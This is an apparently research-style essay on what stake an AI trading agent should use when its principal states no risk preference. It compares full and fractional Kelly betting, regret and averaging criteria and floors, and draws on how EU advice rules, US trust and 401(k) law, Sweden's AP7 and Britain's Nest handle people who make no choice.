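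An agent can choose the fraction by deciding how much to trust its own estimate relative to the market's. Suppose it has seen 7 wins in 10 rounds of an even-money bet and so estimates the chance of winning at 0.7, while the odds imply a chance of 0.5. If it weights the two equally, it arrives at 0.6 and stakes 20%, half of the 40% it would stake on its own estimate alone. The same method works for a simple bet at any odds, so an agent that gives its own estimate a weight of one quarter should stake a quarter of the Kelly amount.

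Some AI trading agents already stake less than the Kelly amount because their probabilities are only estimates. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), for instance, staked a quarter of that amount.

Shrinking every stake by the same fraction may not be the best response to bad estimates. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, describe fractional Kelly as a way to moderate short-term risk and regard estimation error as an open problem. They study a simple market in which a share can only rise or fall by a fixed proportion each round, and add a put option, a contract that pays out if the share ends below a set price. When the investor's estimates are right, the option makes no difference to growth. When they are wrong, portfolios with and without the option perform differently, and the researchers show that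 a suitable mixture of the two is robust in the long run. Their examples concern investors who misjudge the size of the share's movements, so the method may not help an agent that is too confident that the price will rise.

In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) links the fraction to how the trader found the strategy. Someone who tries thousands of strategies on the same past data will probably find one that looks good by chance. Li derives a budget for how much searching and model-fitting the data can support. The budget depends on the amount of independent data and on how predictable the market could be. A trader who has used a share ϰ of it should stake at most 1/(1 + ϰ) of the Kelly amount, which is two-thirds of Kelly after using half the budget and half of Kelly after using all of it.

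These limits depend on assumptions the trader has to make about the market, including how predictable it could be. If those assumptions are roughly right, an agent that searches through thousands of strategies should stake a smaller fraction of Kelly than one that tests only a few on the same data. A developer who sets half Kelly for both would be ignoring the number of strategies each agent tested, which the agents could record themselves.

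## Whether growth-optimal betting suits different utility functions

Kelly betting would be a convenient default if it suited people with very different attitudes to risk, because a developer could then have every agent stake 20% on the example bets without knowing any principal's γ. Supporters sometimes claim that it does suit nearly everyone. They may mean that a Kelly agent almost surely ends up richer than its rivals or that it has the highest median bankroll, and both of these are theorems, at least for long series of bets. They may also mean that it does nearly as well as possible under most utility functions, but this doesn't follow from the theorems and is false for many principals.

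### What the theorems establish

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on the theorem that a Kelly investor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Markowitz thought it fair to call this doing better in the long run, but added that it doesn't imply that someone with a finite life who needs to spend money soon should invest that way.

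The theorem covers which agent is ahead but not by how much. After 1,000 of the example bets, the Kelly agent, which stakes 20%, has about a 99% chance of being ahead of one that stakes 5%. A principal with γ = 4 would still prefer the agent that stakes 5%, because the Kelly agent does so much worse in the worst runs.

The example shows why Kelly betting maximises the median bankroll. If the bettor stakes the same fraction each time, the final bankroll depends only on the number of wins, and more wins always mean more money. The median bankroll after 100 bets is therefore the one produced by 60 wins, and the best stake for exactly 60 wins in 100 is Kelly's 20%. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) cites a proof Ethier published in 2004 that the Kelly system maximises the median.

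An agent could instead try to maximise the 10th percentile, the result it will match or beat about nine times in ten. A LessWrong post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, quotes an argument by John Wentworth that maximising any fixed percentile also leads to the Kelly rule. It does, but only over a long series of bets. After ten bets, the 10th percentile comes from four wins, and the best stake is zero. After 100 bets it comes from 54 wins, for which the best fixed stake is 2 × 0.54 − 1, or 8%. The best stake rises to 16% for 1,000 bets and about 19% for 10,000. A principal who worries about the worst tenth of outcomes would therefore want much less than full Kelly for any series of ordinary length.

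Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts that it maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, and says that nobody claimed otherwise. He cites a 1972 proof by Thorp and Whitley that different risk-averse utility functions lead to different best decisions. The Kelly stake can be far from best for a principal who is more risk-averse. A principal with γ = 4 values 100 rounds of Kelly betting, starting from 100, only as much as receiving 1.8 for certain, even though the median result is about 749 and the chance of finishing below 100 is only about 18%.

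### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a strategy isn't necessarily best just because it almost surely leaves an investor richer than the alternatives. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he accepted that the Kelly rule makes it "virtually certain" that an investor will end up with more money than under another rule if the series is long enough. He denied that this makes the Kelly rule optimal for any finite series, or even a good approximation for investors whose relative risk aversion, γ, is constant but not 1.

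With a constant γ, the best fraction to stake on these bets is the same however many are still to come. A principal with γ = 4 should stake about 5% on each bet, whether there is one bet or 10,000. As the series gets longer, the chance that a Kelly agent will be ahead rises towards 1, but the best stake for this principal never moves towards the Kelly stake of 20%.

Samuelson restated the point in 1979 in a paper written in words of one syllable, *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He opens by conceding that a Kelly investor will beat him with a probability that approaches certainty, but he didn't regard this as a reason to change his own tastes for risk.

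Ziemba agrees with much of this and supports it with a simulation in which investors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each returning an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. Over 1,000 runs, full Kelly had a median of 17,269, but 13% of runs did not finish above the starting amount and the worst ended with 18. Half Kelly had a median of 8,043, fewer than 5% of its runs did not finish ahead, and the worst ended with 145. Ziemba concludes that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory but do not detract from the rule's practical value. That may be right for an investment fund whose clients chose it for its growth, but it doesn't help much with a principal who has expressed no interest in maximising growth.

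### Putting growth before utility

Another group of Kelly's defenders rejects the premise that a person's utility function should decide the matter. Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, distinguishes an average over possible outcomes from an average over time. An agent that stakes half its bankroll on each of the example bets does well on the first average and badly on the second. Peters thinks economists have relied too much on averages over possible outcomes, which no single person experiences. On this view, a person should maximise the rate at which their wealth grows over time, because they have only one life.

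When gains and losses compound, maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did. Peters argued in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that the logarithm describes how wealth grows and need not describe anyone's psychology. He also complained that people can justify reckless behaviour by choosing a utility function that suits it. On the website of their research programme, ergodicity economics, Peters and Hulme claim that people who maximise growth also maximise utility in the long run, while people who follow expected-utility theory do not.

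That claim is true in the sense that whoever ends up richer also ends up with more utility. But it only restates the almost-sure theorem, which Samuelson accepted. It isn't a reason for someone to ignore how badly they might do in the remaining cases.

In one of several replies by economists, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory applies even to one person making one choice. The theory requires that person to consider outcomes that may never happen, as anyone facing a risk must, but it doesn't assume that the person will experience the average.

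They also give an example in which almost nobody would want the option with the higher average growth rate. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with far less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, process B leaves them with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare disaster in B is so extreme on a logarithmic scale. The example is artificial, but it counts equally against treating growth as the only thing that matters and against logarithmic utility.

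In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) argue that the programme is traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) respond that Ford and Kay misunderstood the theory, which they say has predicted laboratory results that expected utility theory did not.

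In the main experiment of this kind, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between gambles that added or subtracted money in one condition and multiplied their wealth in the other. People behaved roughly as if their utility was linear when the gambles were additive and logarithmic when they were multiplicative, as growth maximisation predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of the 312 rounds in each condition counted towards payment, so participants weren't really living through a long process of growth. They add that multiplicative gambles are harder to understand, which could by itself make people more cautious.

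If this finding holds up, it may be the growth camp's best argument for a Kelly default, because it suggests that many people want something close to Kelly betting when their money compounds. But a developer who used this argument would be relying on people's preferences, as expected-utility theory does.

Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, concedes that Samuelson's criticism won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. Toda's own objection is that the growth rule gives no guidance on ordinary financial problems, such as how much a person with an uncertain income should spend and invest in youth, middle age and retirement. An agent whose principal regularly adds or withdraws money faces a similar problem.

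Other measures besides Kelly's rule also put the long run first. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth rate by how much growth varies. Applied to the same 60% even-money bet, this measure gives a best stake of zero. Someone has to choose between these measures, and doing so involves a judgment about risk.

### What decides the matter over very long horizons

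Samuelson gave examples in which rare events outweighed typical ones. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, work out which rare events matter and what an investor should do about them. (Their co-author is Larry Samuelson, an economist at Yale.)

In their model, an investor chooses a policy at the start, such as a fixed stake, and keeps to it for T periods. Final wealth then depends only on how often each kind of period occurs. In the example, a win rate far from 60% becomes less likely as T grows, by the law of large numbers. The probability of a win rate q shrinks roughly like e^(−I(q)T), where I(q) measures how untypical q is. But the bankroll that results from that win rate also grows or shrinks exponentially with T, so an extremely rare run can contribute more to expected utility than all the ordinary ones together.

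Write r(a, q) for the growth rate that policy a produces when the win rate is q. Eden and colleagues prove that over a long horizon, an investor with γ below 1 values the policy as much as a sure growth rate of

max over q of [r(a, q) − I(q)/(1 − γ)].

An investor with γ above 1 values it at

min over q of [r(a, q) + I(q)/(γ − 1)].

The bolder investor evaluates each policy as if luck will be unusually good, and the more cautious one as if it will be unusually bad. In both cases, I(q) limits how far the imagined win rate can differ from the true one. As γ approaches 1, the Kelly case, this limit tightens until only the true rate remains.

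The formulas give a simple result for the example bets.

| γ | Win rate that decides the choice | Best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% |
| 4 | 53% | 5% |

Each stake would be the Kelly stake if the win rate in its row were the true one. Eden and colleagues prove the general result that the best portfolio for any investor with a constant γ is a Kelly portfolio for distorted probabilities. Investors who would reject the Kelly stake for the true probabilities can therefore still use Kelly's method by applying it to the distorted ones.

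The win rates that determine the best stake need not look unusual over short periods. An agent has about a 4% chance of winning at least 69 of 100 bets. Its chance of winning at least 69% of 1,000 bets is about one in a billion, yet a principal with γ = 0.5 should still account for such runs when choosing a stake.

The model allows for losing streaks. If one loss makes another more likely, unusually low win rates become more common, even when the overall rate stays at 60%. The typical result doesn't change, so the Kelly stake doesn't either, but investors with γ above 1 are worse off.

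Eden and colleagues also consider people who want great wealth but fear ruin, a combination no single γ can represent. One of their examples uses the utility function w − 1/w, which is nearly risk-neutral for large sums but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The investor divides money between cash, which loses 3% a period, and a share that gains 10% with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 80%. A risk-neutral investor would hold only the share, for the equivalent of about 5.4% growth a period. An investor with utility w − 1/w holds 87% in the share and gets the equivalent of 4.3%. The Kelly portfolio would hold about 82% in the share, so fear of ruin doesn't necessarily make someone more cautious than a Kelly investor.

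This investor can recover the lost growth by splitting the money into two funds at the start and never moving any between them. One fund holds only the share, for the chance of great wealth. The other holds the best portfolio for γ = 2, with about half its money in the share, to protect against ruin. The first is the Kelly portfolio for optimistic probabilities, and the second is the Kelly portfolio for pessimistic ones.

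Some of the results are hard to accept as advice. For example, an investor with a constant γ would not give up even a tiny part of the long-run growth rate for a perfect forecast of how many good and bad periods lie ahead. The investor's policy already suits the one frequency of good periods that dominates the calculation, and better choices at other frequencies add too little to matter. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should reason like this, and ask whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over such long horizons.

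A principal might think it absurd for an agent to plan around a run that it would see once in a billion attempts, which gives some support to Kelly betting. But a principal with γ = 4 would also prefer staking 5% to the Kelly stake of 20% on a single bet, where the chance of losing is 40%. The more doubtful assumption is that anyone has the same γ over such a huge range of wealth. Someone who wants to stake 5% when they have 100 may want to stake a different share once they have a million.

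### What each stake is worth to five principals

How much a Kelly default hurts people depends on how far their risk aversion γ is from 1. The next table gives the certainty equivalent of one round of the example bet, as a percentage of the bankroll. A value of 1.0 means that the principal is indifferent between the bet and a sure gain of 1% a round. If γ is constant, the figures compound, so they apply to series of any length.

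| γ | Stake 5% | Stake 10% | Stake 20% | Best stake for this γ | Value at best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 38% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 5% | 0.5 |

A principal with γ = 2 values full Kelly exactly as much as not betting. Their certainty equivalent is 1 divided by the average of 1/bankroll, and full Kelly leaves that average unchanged from round to round. A principal with γ = 4 dislikes full Kelly as much as a sure loss of about 4% a round. Half Kelly leaves all five principals better off than not betting, although the one with γ = 4 barely benefits.

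A formula from Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, helps to explain the pattern. They study a planner who must make the same kind of investment for many people whose γ differs. With returns that follow a lognormal distribution, the value of an investment rises in proportion to the amount at risk, while the penalty for risk rises with γ times its square. For the example bets, the value of staking f is roughly

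0.2f − γf²/2.

The best stake is then the Kelly stake divided by γ. As with growth, staking twice the best amount gives up the whole benefit of betting, while staking half of it gives up only a quarter, whatever the principal's γ. Only people whose γ is below 2/c are better off staking c times the Kelly amount than not betting. The limit is γ = 2 for full Kelly and about γ = 4 for half Kelly. Someone with γ = 8 would consider half Kelly as bad as a sure loss of about 1.9% a round.

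But the less risk-averse principals in the table have much more to gain in absolute terms. Half Kelly costs the principal with γ = 0.5 the equivalent of 2.2% a round, which is more than the principal with γ = 1 could gain from any stake. A developer setting one default needs a way to weigh these losses against each other.

### Choosing by the largest regret

A developer can compare defaults by regret, the difference between what a principal gets from the default and what they could have had from their own best stake, and pick the default whose largest regret is smallest. The developer then doesn't have to guess how many principals there are of each kind, but still has to decide which kinds to consider.

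| Values of γ considered | Largest regret at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 19.0 | 18.0 | **16.0** |
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 3.1 | **2.2** | 4.5 |
| 0.5, 1, 2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | **1.0** |
| 2, 4 | **0.3** | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Each of the three stakes is best for some set of principals. If the set includes a risk-neutral principal (γ = 0), full Kelly is the best of the three, because that principal wants to stake everything and has enormous regret at any smaller stake. A developer who could choose any stake for that set would choose about 32%, which for the principal with γ = 4 is as bad as losing about 13% a round for certain. Hardly anyone wants to bet all their money on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, so a developer has good reason to leave out γ = 0. Half Kelly then has the smallest regret of the three.

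Balter and Schweizer find that, in their lognormal model, a planner who knows only that γ lies between a and b minimizes the largest possible regret by acting as if γ were √(ab). For a range from 0.5 to 4, that is about 1.4, which suggests a stake of about 14% on the example bets. For a range from 0.25 to 4 it is exactly 1, or full Kelly, and for a range from 1 to 4 it is 2, or half Kelly. The method needs a lower limit above zero, because the recommended risk grows without bound as that limit approaches zero.

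Balter and Schweizer also consider a planner who maximises the certainty equivalent of whoever would be worst off. This planner always serves the most risk-averse person in the range and ignores everyone else. The rule is close to the default that Buchak defends, but Balter and Schweizer find it unsatisfying because it performs poorly for everyone less cautious.

### Choosing by an average

A developer who can roughly estimate the share of each kind of principal can instead compare average certainty equivalents per round. The next table shows these averages for invented shares.

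| Shares of principals with γ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | Stake 5% | Stake 10% | Stake 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.8 | **1.3** | 1.0 |
| 10%, 30%, 40%, 15%, 5% | 0.9 | 1.5 | **1.9** |
| 0%, 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% | **0.6** | 0.5 | −2.2 |

Half Kelly can have a higher average than full Kelly even if only a fairly small share of principals are very cautious. If every principal has a relative risk aversion (γ) of either 1 or 4, this happens once about 12% of them have γ = 4. Risk-neutral principals raise full Kelly's average relative to half Kelly's, but it takes about two of them to offset one with γ = 4.

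The average also depends on how many bets the agents make before the developer takes it. Suppose the five kinds are equally common and each principal's agent makes 100 bets. Averaging the final certainty equivalents in money gives about 1,580 for full Kelly and 425 for half Kelly, which reverses the ranking in the first row. This happens because the large gains of the two boldest kinds compound. Balter and Schweizer show that the average no longer depends on the horizon if the planner averages the growth rates of people's certainty equivalents. The planner should then choose the stake that is best for the average γ. With equal shares, the average γ is 1.5 and the best stake is about 13%.

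A developer who worries that the default serves the wrong people can also offer a few settings. Balter and Schweizer prove that if γ lies between 1 and 10, tailoring the strategy to each person could produce up to about three times the benefit of the best single strategy, where benefit means growth above the risk-free rate. Tailoring adds at most 37% over a choice of two options, and at most 9% over a choice of four. This assumes that people know their own γ well enough to pick the right option. Those who say nothing would still get the default.

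For principals with γ between about 0.5 and 4, half Kelly is a reasonable compromise, since it never gives them lower expected utility than not betting. Believing that most people are less cautious than this range implies would support full Kelly, while believing that many are more cautious would support quarter Kelly. This choice can't be settled mathematically, because it depends on which utility functions are plausible or common.

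### Adding a floor

Half Kelly can still lose most of the bankroll. Ten straight losses would reduce 100 to 35, which would be a disaster for a principal who needed 50. An agent can combine fractional Kelly with a floor by setting aside 50 and staking 10% of the rest. The table gives certainty equivalents after ten bets, starting from 100.

| γ | Best stake for this γ | Half Kelly | Lock away 50, stake 20% of the rest | Lock away 50, stake 10% of the rest |
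|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 619 | 122 | 124 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 119 | 120 | 110 |
| 1 | 122 | 116 | 116 | 109 |
| 2 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | 105 | 100 | 101 | 105 |
| Worst case | depends on γ | 35 | 55 | 67 |

The combined rule in the last column leaves principals with γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 worse off than half Kelly would, by about 11, 9, 7 and 3 respectively, and leaves the principal with γ = 4 better off by about 5. Compared with their own best stakes, the first four are worse off by about 508, 38, 13 and 3, and the principal with γ = 4 loses almost nothing.

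A developer may not need both a floor and half Kelly. A floor that locks away 50 and uses full Kelly on the rest is worth nearly the same as half Kelly to all five principals, and its worst case is 20 higher. Half Kelly amounts to keeping half the money in cash and half in a full-Kelly fund, and rebalancing after every bet. The floor starts with the same split but never moves money between the halves, like the two-fund investor in Eden and colleagues' example. Half Kelly, by contrast, keeps drawing on the cash to make further bets after losses.

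Over longer periods, the floor matters most to cautious principals. After 100 rounds, someone with γ = 4 values full Kelly at 1.8, half Kelly at about 102, full Kelly above a floor of 50 at about 120, and the combined rule at about 160. The floor removes the terrible runs that dominate this principal's calculation, but it also lowers the typical result. The median after 100 rounds is about 275 under the combined rule, 450 under half Kelly and 749 under full Kelly.

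As the bankroll grows, a fixed floor protects a smaller share of it. *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) studies growth-optimal investing with a limit on how far wealth may fall from its highest point so far, and presents this as a way to connect Kelly's approach with Samuelson's. With a 50% limit, an agent that had turned 100 into 300 could not fall below 150. Ziemba and MacLean (2011) also recommend limiting such falls when people use the Kelly rule in practice. But a floor that rises with the bankroll continues to keep a large part of it from being risked. A 50% limit cuts the long-run growth rate to roughly half that of full Kelly, or about 1% a round on the example bets, whereas half Kelly without a floor grows at 1.5%.

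## How pension, trust and investment rules treat people who state no preference

Long before AI agents existed, advisers, trustees and pension funds managed money for people who stated no risk preference. They don't know each person's γ either, and the law requires very different things of them. An adviser in the European Union has to ask clients about their attitude to risk. An American trustee has to work out what would suit the trust. A pension fund has to invest each contribution whether or not the saver replies, and when a young saver doesn't reply, Sweden's default fund puts all the money it manages for them into shares.

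### Asking first

EU law requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to check that what they propose suits the client. They must find out about the client's knowledge and experience of investing, ability to bear losses, and objectives, including risk tolerance (European Commission, 2020). If the client won't provide the necessary information, the firm may not recommend investments or services to them. The EU's securities regulator confirmed this in an answer about clients who refuse to disclose their finances, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation (2016). A firm that uses an automated system to advise clients or trade for them remains just as responsible for the check, under rules that Better Regulation also reproduces.

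The list separates ability to bear losses from tolerance for risk, and an agent would need to know about both. They can differ, since someone with £500,000 may hate losing £500 and someone who needs £500 for rent may be keen to gamble it. An agent could use bank balances, bills and debts to estimate what losses its principal can bear, but it would usually have to ask how much risk the principal wants to take.

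When a firm declines to advise a client who hasn't answered its questions, the client's money stays where it is, although the firm hasn't chosen a level of risk for them. At 3% inflation, £10,000 in an account that pays no interest loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years. This could matter a good deal to a client who never answers, though it hardly matters to one who takes a week.

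### Prudence across a whole portfolio

A trustee manages property for beneficiaries, who may be small children with no view on risk. American states typically hold trustees to a "prudent investor" standard. The Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution, and to consider the trust's purposes, terms and payments due. The trustee must also have an overall strategy whose risk and return are reasonably suited to the trust.

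A trustee can be cautious in this sense without choosing the safest investments. Under a Florida provision published by the state's House of Representatives, no investment is prudent or imprudent taken alone. Suppose a trustee puts $5,000 of a $100,000 trust into a start-up. If the company fails, the trust loses 5%, which it can probably survive. Putting all $100,000 into the same company could end the trust. Holding only cash for a child who will need the money in 20 years might also be a mistake. The official note to the uniform act behind these laws, quoted by the Californian law firm Stimmel Law, calls the trade-off between risk and return the "central consideration" for trustees.

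This standard is less cautious than Buchak's default, and it depends more on the beneficiary's circumstances than on their attitude to risk. A trust that must pay a student's fees next year can bear less risk than one meant to support a newborn in adulthood. But two prudent trustees could hold quite different portfolios for the same trust, so a developer who adopted the standard would need to add a more specific rule, such as a floor.

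The prudent investor rule is a default. The Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) lets the terms of a trust expand, restrict or eliminate it. Whoever sets up the trust can choose a riskier or safer approach, much as a principal could change an agent's settings.

### Why the US rule discourages cash

When American workers join a workplace retirement plan without choosing investments, the plan has to choose for them. An employer worried about lawsuits might prefer a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and rarely loses value. In 2007 the Department of Labor gave employers a reason to choose something else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fiduciary relief for investments in qualified default investment alternatives* (2010) treats workers who make no choice as if they had exercised control over the money, if it goes into a qualifying default. This protects the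 employer from liability for how the investment performs, but it doesn't show that the workers wanted that investment.

Qualifying defaults include funds and managed accounts that adjust to a worker's age or retirement date, and balanced funds designed for the workforce as a whole, according to *QDIA Basics*, a guide from the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR. Products that aim only to preserve capital qualify for just the first 120 days, as the law firm Goodwin (2007) explained when the rule came out. Employers may use them as a default for longer, but without the special protection.

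The Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) accepts that money market funds and similar products may be prudent for some workers, and allows a qualifying default to hold them as part of a mix. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2007), the department excluded them as standalone defaults because it expected that fewer workers would be adequately prepared for retirement if more plans used them this way. It also worried that people would take their inclusion as an endorsement of such products for long-term saving. The 120-day exception is meant to simplify administration when workers leave the plan soon after joining.

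The rule does guard against one kind of ruin. Goodwin notes that a default generally can't put workers' contributions directly into their own employer's shares. If it could, a worker whose employer collapsed might lose their wages and savings at the same time.

### What caution costs a saver

The table illustrates the department's worry about retirement savings. It shows the final pot for someone who saves £100 a month for 40 years, or £48,000 in total, at different returns after inflation.

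| Return after inflation | Pot after 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year throughout | £59,000 |
| 5% a year throughout | £153,000 |
| 1% for the first five years, then 5% | £149,000 |
| 5% for 35 years, then 1% for the last five | £126,000 |
| 5% throughout, but the saver stops paying in after five years | £39,000 |

This saver would end up with £94,000 less by investing cautiously throughout. Nest, a large British workplace pension scheme, projects a similar gap in its *Scheme annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). A typical member who starts at 22 and saves for 40 years would end up with about £122,000 in the default funds or £56,000 in the cautious Lower Growth Fund, after charges and in today's money.

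Both comparisons assume steady returns, which makes the riskier investment look better than it would to a cautious person. If shares return 5% on average but vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 16%, someone with a γ above about 3 would prefer a sure 1% to keeping everything in shares. But a person with γ = 3 would prefer putting about half their money in shares to either option. So even fairly risk-averse people would choose a mixed fund over cash, at least if they can wait 40 years.

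Five cautious years cost the saver less than £4,000 at the start but about £27,000 at the end, because the pot is much larger by then. Pension funds usually accept the later cost because a 40% crash just before retirement would take 40% of the final pot, while the same crash after five years of saving would take only about 10%.

### Sweden's bold default

Sweden's state pension takes contributions worth 18.5% of pay. Of this, 16 percentage points go to the income pension, which follows growth in the country's incomes. The other 2.5 points go to the premium pension, which people can invest in funds they choose. If they don't choose, the money goes to AP7 Såfa, a default run by the state fund AP7. Såfa keeps all of a saver's money in AP7's equity fund until age 55, then gradually moves two-thirds of it into bonds by age 75.

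The equity fund also uses leverage, which normally magnifies market movements 1.25 times, so a 40% fall in share prices would cost savers about half their money. AP7 argues that leverage should benefit savers in the long run, and its board can reduce it to protect the fund. AP7 cut the leverage from 1.5 to 1.25 in 2015, according to the pensions magazine IPE (2016). Both figures are well below the 2.22 (222%) that Thorp calculated for a Kelly investor.

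AP7 rates the default as very high risk for savers under 55, but considers the state pension as a whole only moderately risky. Even with leverage, only about 17% of a young saver's total contributions follow the stock market. The income pension limits how much savers can lose on the riskier part, much as the locked-away 50 does in the betting example. An agent that copied AP7's 125% exposure with all of its principal's savings would take about seven times as much risk.

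AP7 aims to beat the income pension by at least 2 percentage points a year over a working life, according to its *Investment strategy*. Its results vary a lot from year to year. The equity fund gained 29.8% in 2024, according to IPE, and lost 4.3% in the first half of 2025, according to European Pensions' *Swedish AP Funds report mixed results; consolidation work remains 'on track'*.

Only 13% of savers who chose their own funds in Sweden's premium pension system have outperformed the default over the long term, although about half did in 2025. The figures come from a Swedish Pensions Agency report covered in European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform AP7*. Savers who made no choice have therefore done well so far. This doesn't show that they would have agreed to the risk, because a leveraged share fund like the default will usually beat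 more cautious choices when share prices rise strongly.

### Britain's cautious start

The British government set up the pension scheme Nest mainly for low and moderate earners, many of whom had never had a pension. In 2011 Nest announced that young members would start in a lower-risk "foundation phase" meant to help them form a saving habit, according to Funds Europe's *Nest trustees focus on behavioural finance* (2011). The phase would last up to five years and aim only to keep pace with inflation.

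Investing cautiously in a saver's early years does little to protect the final pot, and Nest's reasons for it had more to do with how new savers might react to losses. NEST Corporation's *Understanding reactions to volatility and loss* (2010) describes group discussions in which 102 people, most of them similar to Nest's future members, considered imaginary falls in their pensions. They reacted with anger and disbelief, and most often thought they would stop contributing. Young single people without children seemed the most ready to act immediately.

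Nest also published a study, reported by IPE, which found that 14% of savers in its target group stopped contributing during the financial crisis, compared with 10% of all the savers examined. But low earners may have stopped because they had lost work and needed the money, in which case a safer fund would have made little difference.

When the people in the discussions chose between strategies, they preferred a medium chance of gain and loss to a low chance of both. But a person's stated preference may not predict how they will react to a loss. An agent that asked these people about risk would have recorded "medium", and might then have lost them as customers after the first bad year.

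The foundation phase could be worthwhile even if it changed the behaviour of only a few people. In the table, a cautious start costs a saver less than £4,000, while stopping contributions after five years leaves a saver with about £114,000 less than carrying on. The average pot would break even if the phase persuaded an extra 3.3% of savers to keep contributing, but we can't tell from the discussions whether it does.

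Nest has kept the phase but made it less cautious. Its investment principles for 2023 to 2026 say that the phase typically lasts two to five years and is meant to beat inflation while reducing short-term swings. In March 2026, the fund for its youngest members held 37% of its money in listed shares, compared with 48% for a typical fund in the main growth phase.

Consultants have criticised Nest for putting young people into lower-risk assets. *Liz Fernando profile* (Simon, 2026) reports that Fernando, Nest's chief investment officer, responded that this lower-risk phase now makes more use of private investments. She argues that their prices are stable, like those of bonds, but their returns are much better. Private investments can look more stable than they are because nobody trades them every day. This apparent stability may suit a fund that wants to avoid alarming new savers, but it would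 be little help to an agent whose principal might need the money next week.

### How many people keep the default

Nearly 97% of Nest's 14 million members were in its default funds in March 2026. They could have switched for free to other funds, including a higher-risk one and a lower-growth one. Balter and Schweizer found a benefit in offering a few settings, but that benefit depends on people using them.

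The figure is weak evidence of whether members like the default. About 10 million of them weren't contributing at the time, and some may have forgotten they had an account. Members are more likely to act when a decision affects their pay. In the year to March 2026, about 1.24 million people joined and 212,000 opted out or left after enrolling, equivalent to 17% of those who joined.

Defaults may also have less effect over a working life than they do at first. Taha Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that automatic enrolment raises people's saving much more in the short run than in the long run, because workers whose employers don't enrol them tend to catch up later. That study measured how much people save, and a default for investment risk could last longer, since people see contributions on their payslips but may never look at what their pension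 fund holds. Users may likewise never look at an AI agent's risk setting, so a developer who found that 97% of them had kept a half-Kelly default could not conclude that it suited them.

### From monthly contributions to trades every minute

Pension funds can take market risk partly because their savers have decades to recover from losses and keep contributing. They also spread their investments widely. AP7, for example, holds shares in more than 2,100 companies. Nest can pass retiring members' investments on to younger members, so it doesn't have to sell them at low prices in a crash. An agent with a single budget and a deadline may have none of these advantages, so the success of AP7's default is only weak evidence that such an agent should take similar risks.

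The US regulator's case against cash is also weaker for short tasks. On £1,000, the difference between earning 1% and 5% a year is about £13 over 120 days. An agent that was cautious for its first few weeks while it learned about its principal would therefore usually cost them very little. Caution would cost more if the agent had many good opportunities in quick succession, because the cost grows with each one it passes up. A developer might therefore end the cautious period after a set number of trades rather than days.

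The European approach of asking first should suit agents better than pension funds. Nest can't interview 14 million people who mostly ignore their pensions, but an agent is often talking to its principal anyway. It could ask what losses the principal can bear and how much risk they want, then use the answers for thousands of trades. It would need to ask again if the principal's circumstances changed, which can happen much faster than the ageing pension funds plan for.

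Trustees must judge risk across the whole portfolio. An agent that makes many small trades has particular reason to do the same, because linked trades can look harmless individually but be risky together. But unlike a trustee, who can see the whole trust, an agent may see only one of its principal's accounts.

A fast agent also leaves its principal less time to correct a bad setting. Someone who pays into a pension every month for 40 years makes 480 contributions, while an agent that bets once a minute makes 480 bets in eight hours. If it staked half its bankroll on each of the example bets, it would typically turn £100 into less than a penny in that time. A pension saver can find a mistake in an annual statement and still have most of their money, but this agent's principal could lose everything in a working day. A fast agent therefore needs a limit that stops it automatically after a large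 loss, even if its principal has agreed to take a lot of risk.

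## What AI agents do when no risk preference is given

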